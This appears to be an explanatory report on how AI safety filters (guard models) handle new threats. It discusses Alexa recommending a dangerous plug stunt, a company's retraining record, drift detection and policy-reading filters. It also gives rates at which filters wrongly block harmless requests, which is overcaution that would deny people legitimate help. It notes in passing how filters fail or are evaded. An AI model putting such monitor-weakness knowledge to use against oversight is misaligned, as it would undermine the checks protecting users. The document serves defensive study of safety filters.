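A web search can also return dangerous content. In December 2021, the BBC reported that a ten-year-old American girl had asked Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, for a challenge. Alexa read out a stunt from the web that involved a live electrical plug and could have seriously injured her. Her mother was with her, and the girl did not try it. Amazon said it had fixed the error.

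The Alexa case is an early example of a harmless question leading to a dangerous page, a problem that the *SAFESEARCH* benchmark later tested with fake pages. The case has little to do with a training cutoff, because Alexa was not a modern chatbot at the time and the stunt had been circulating on social media for about a year.

Fixing one answer may leave the underlying problem in place. Full Fact's *Amazon’s Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* describes a later series of mistakes in which Alexa presented false claims as the findings of fact-checking organisations. Amazon said it was working on the problem, and the original questions stopped producing errors, but Alexa made the same kind of mistake when Full Fact tried different questions.

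#### What a single case can show

An incident with a chatbot proves that a product can fail in a particular way and gives testers something to check for. Doctors similarly publish reports on individual patients to warn one another about possible side effects, then use larger studies to find out how common the effects are.

A public incident can't show how often a failure happens, partly because people notice some errors much more than others. The Decoder noted that users quickly caught chatbots' mistakes about the Trump shooting because everybody knew about it, while mistakes on less familiar subjects probably go undetected. A wrong answer about a little-known drug could mislead people for months before anyone reported it.

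An audit that counts both good and bad answers can measure how often chatbots make mistakes. One such audit, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, found the mistake about the pope. Journalists from European and other public broadcasters judged more than 3,000 answers, and about a fifth had major accuracy problems, including invented or outdated information.

Testers can also follow up an incident by asking the same question many times. Even 100 good answers wouldn't prove that a company had solved the problem, because a chatbot that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 100 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Testers could check whether the training cutoff caused Grok's answer about Mamdani by running a time-split test with questions about mayors, with search on and off.

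## How safety filters handle threats that appear after training

Many AI products include a guard model, a separate and usually smaller model that screens requests or responses for harmful content. The filter that blocked many of the probes meant for o3-mini did a similar job. A company can replace its guard model without retraining the main model, so a product could in principle handle a threat that emerged last week even if the main model's knowledge cutoff was a year ago.

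### Why a guard model has its own cutoff

Most guard models start as ordinary language models. Developers then train them on thousands of examples with labels such as "safe" and "unsafe". OpenAI explains in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that a filter of this type is not trained on the written policy behind the labels. It has to infer the rules from what the unsafe examples have in common, and developers have to retrain it to change those rules.

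A safety filter has two relevant dates, the knowledge cutoff of its underlying model and the date of its labelled examples. It can miss a threat because the harmful content is of a new kind, or because familiar harmful content comes in an unfamiliar form. Unfamiliar forms come mostly from people trying to get past the filter. New drugs and scams are more likely to produce new kinds of harmful content, which are the subject here.

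### Sangfor's record of updating a filter

The most detailed public record comes from Sangfor, a Chinese company that sells a guard model to businesses. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how an automated system updated the model. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor and the lead author was an intern there, so the company is reporting on its own product.

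Sangfor put the first version into service on March 30, 2026. It had 1.7 billion parameters and about 200,000 training records. Between April and June, 15 threats in customers' traffic called for an update. The system dealt with 14 of them and staff took over the other. The researchers selected six for their paper, three of which involved content that the filter had not been trained on:

- **Territorial misinformation:** false claims about which country a place belongs to, such as a question that treats Chongqing as a South Korean city
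- **Dangerous safety advice:** for example, telling people to switch on an exhaust fan during a gas leak, which can ignite the gas
- **Gambling help:** betting systems, cheating and encouragement to gamble

For each update, staff confirm the threat and supply a description with at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For new kinds of content, the harmless examples cover the same subject as the harmful ones, so the filter can't separate them by topic alone. The system keeps every example that the current filter misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, plus some of the easier ones, and trains a new filter on these and the examples from earlier updates.

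An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did everything. These times are measured from when staff confirm the threat, so they exclude the time it went unnoticed.

The table gives F1 scores out of 100. The last column shows the best score among eight fixed guard models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters.

| New category | Test items | First version | After its own update | After all six updates | Best fixed model |
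|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial misinformation | 3,829 | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 27.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 184 | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 88.8 |
| Gambling help | 756 | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 84.2 |

The fixed models' scores look even worse next to those of a filter that flags everything. The safety-advice set has 128 harmful items and 56 harmless ones, so such a filter would have an F1 of 2 × 128 / (2 × 128 + 56) = 82%. It would score 69% on territorial misinformation and 64% on gambling. All eight fixed models must have missed most of the territorial claims.

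That probably has more to do with their rules than their age. A false statement about who owns Chongqing is unlikely to break the rules of a filter from Google or Meta. Ming and colleagues also point out that some of the fixed models work mainly in English, while the tests mix English and Chinese.

The three categories were new to Sangfor's filter, but the problems they cover, such as bad advice about gas leaks, are old. The record is therefore good evidence of how fast a company can fill a known gap, but weak evidence of how well filters handle events after their cutoff.

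The test sets also favour the later versions because the researchers built them largely from traffic that the deployed filter had got wrong, which lowers the early scores. They had no independent tests for the three content categories, and the same staff defined each category for both training and testing. Scores of 99 may be hard to repeat on another company's traffic.

#### What the filter learned from each update

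Training on one new category did little to improve the filter's score on the next. The score on dangerous safety advice was 71 just before the update for territorial misinformation and 70 after it, even though both categories involve false statements. The gambling score stayed between 52 and 60 until the training included gambling examples.

Ming and colleagues also repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-2B, a newer and slightly larger model than the Qwen3 model in Sangfor's product. With the original labelled data, it scored 17, 37 and 47 on the three categories, worse than the first version on all of them. After the same six updates, it scored at least 98 on each. For these threats, the date of the labelled examples mattered far more than the underlying model's knowledge cutoff.

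### When to retest a filter

A safety filter's output does not show when the filter has become outdated. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) gives the example of a filter whose accuracy falls from 95% to 80%. No one would notice the drop until someone labeled new examples, which could take days or weeks.

One might hope to notice a new threat because the text coming in looks different. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, tested this with a small filter for toxic comments. They trained it on older comments from a public collection and ran it on 6,500 comments from 2017, then measured several kinds of change:

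| Signal | Change | Alarm level | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall difference in text | 0.078 | 0.30 | No |
| Share of comments attacking people's identity | +3.3 points | +0.5 points | Yes |
| Share of comments that were toxic and missed | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | Yes |
| Filter's average uncertainty | +0.007 | +0.03 | No |

The overall measure did not detect a change in the type of harm, and the filter's confidence fell only slightly. But the researchers chose the alarm thresholds themselves, and 0.30 was very high. Even switching to a different collection of hate speech produced an overall difference of only 0.28. A lower threshold might have caught both changes, though perhaps with frequent false alarms.

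The two signals that triggered an alarm depended on human labels, which the old comments already had. A live service would have to pay people to label a sample or wait for complaints.

Malware detection has a similar problem. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) trained a detector on three months of data and tested it on each later month. The detector caught 97% to 99% of malware from known families but only 70% to 96% from new ones. Even so, its overall score for separating malware from harmless programs never fell below 0.998 out of 1.

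These results suggest retesting by type of harm when a new threat is reported, instead of waiting for overall traffic to change. A random sample of 100 labelled requests would usually reveal a fall in accuracy from 95% to 80%. But if a new scam accounts for one request in 1,000 and the filter misses every case, overall accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points, and a random sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of including the scam.

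To find new threats, Sangfor searches for groups of at least 30 similar requests that are unlike anything in the training data, which staff then review. Customers also report problems, as when a bank noticed that gambling requests were getting through the filter. Both methods find a threat only after people have started using it, so testers could also write probes based on the first public warnings.

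### Retraining one filter or adding others

Sangfor retrains its whole filter for each new threat. A developer can instead leave the existing filter unchanged and add a specialist filter. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, built a system with five small filters, each for one area of harm, such as cybersecurity or physical harm. Another model, the router, selects which filters should check each conversation. To cover a new area, a developer trains one more filter and updates the router.

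The researchers simulated new threats by introducing the five areas one at a time. When they trained a single filter on each area in turn, it became worse at identifying the category of harm. The system of specialists kept more of this ability, but its router was given a refresher containing 20% of the data from all the areas. A single filter might have forgotten less with the same refresher.

When all the data was available from the start, the best single filter and the best system of specialists each told safe from unsafe conversations 89.2% of the time. The main advantage of specialists is therefore that they need less training to update. That may not matter much to Sangfor, which can train its small filter in about six hours on eight chips, but it would matter more for a large filter or a growing set of old examples.

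Specialists also depend on the router. If it takes a new scam for an ordinary message, no specialist ever sees it.

### Filters that read written rules

Some newer guard models take a written policy as input along with the content they check, so a developer can respond to a new threat by adding a rule, without retraining the model. OpenAI released two such models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. Five months later, it published safety rules for teenage users, written as prompts for these models, in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

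A rule can also supply information that the filter lacks. If the rule gives a drug's new street name and explains what the drug is, the filter doesn't need to have learned the name in training.

OpenAI says it can update the policies for its in-house version faster than it could retrain a filter, but it has also found that filters trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate. Reading and reasoning about a policy also takes a lot of computing power, up to 16% of the total in some recent launches. It may be possible to reduce this. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) describes a policy-reading filter that skips the written reasoning and runs about 11 times as fast as a comparable model that includes it.

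#### How well they follow new rules

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on 1,000 conversations, each with three sets of rules. The easiest set has about 16 separate rules in ordinary language. The hardest has about 33 rules, which interact and use invented concepts that a model has to learn from the policy. This hardest set is a stand-in for rules written after training.

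A model had to name exactly the rules that a conversation broke:

| Model | Ordinary rules | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 8.0% |

Exact matching is a harsh standard. If a filter judged each of 33 rules correctly 94% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would get all of them right in only 0.94³³ = 13% of conversations. Applying one plain rule that a company adds about a new scam is also easier than applying a whole policy of invented concepts. Checking rules one at a time helped the smaller model a lot, but it requires running the filter once per rule.

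Training can make a filter better at following rules, but the improvement may be narrow. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained a filter on 40,000 policies and tested it on rules it hadn't seen. It beat GPT-4o-mini, while Meta's Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 13.1%. But many of those rules concerned business matters such as refunds. On the ordinary safety rules in *SafePyramid*, DynaGuard found the exact set of rules only 6.5% of the time, even when it judged one rule at a time. Similarly, in *UniGuard* (2026), training with written policies raised a small filter's score from 64.8 to 70.3 on a test from the same source but barely helped on two others.

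A written rule therefore looks like a useful stopgap for the first days of a new threat, while a company collects enough examples to train on. Relying on the rule would be risky without first testing whether the filter follows it on both harmful and harmless cases.

### What an update can break

A newer filter may be worse at catching older harms. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 guard models on rules from more than 150 policy documents. On rules for online communities, Llama Guard's F1 score rose from 60.9 in version 2 to 63.3 in version 3 and 65.9 in version 4. On rules based on the EU's privacy law, it fell from 64.4 to 32.7 and then to 6.0. Meta may have changed what it wanted the filter to flag, so the drop isn't necessarily forgetting, but a business that relied on version 2 for privacy would have lost most of that protection by upgrading to version 4.

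Sangfor limits forgetting by retraining on old examples and by refusing to release an update that lowers the score on any earlier threat by more than five points. Across six public safety tests, the last version scored higher than the first on five and 0.2 points lower on the sixth. The gambling update lowered the score on one of these tests by four points, but later updates recovered most of the loss.

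An updated filter may also block harmless requests. On Sangfor's gambling test, the first version caught 43% of the harmful items and wrongly flagged 18% of the harmless ones. The updated filter caught 99% and wrongly flagged 1.5%. The choice of training examples made a large difference. A version trained only on the new examples that were hard for the old filter wrongly flagged 8.8% of the harmless items.

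If 100 of 10,000 requests were harmful, the updated filter would correctly block about 99 of them, but its 1.5% error rate on harmless requests would also block about 149 of those. The real number of wrongly blocked requests should be lower, because the harmless requests in the test were unusually difficult to classify. But such requests may come from the people who most need an answer, such as a bank employee asking how to detect illegal transfers or a parent asking about a new drug.

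A filter that is left unchanged can also start flagging more harmless inputs. The malware researchers set their detector to flag 0.1% of harmless programs, but without retraining, it flagged 0.35% in one later month and 0.62% in another. Retraining it every month kept the rate below 0.2% in all but one month.
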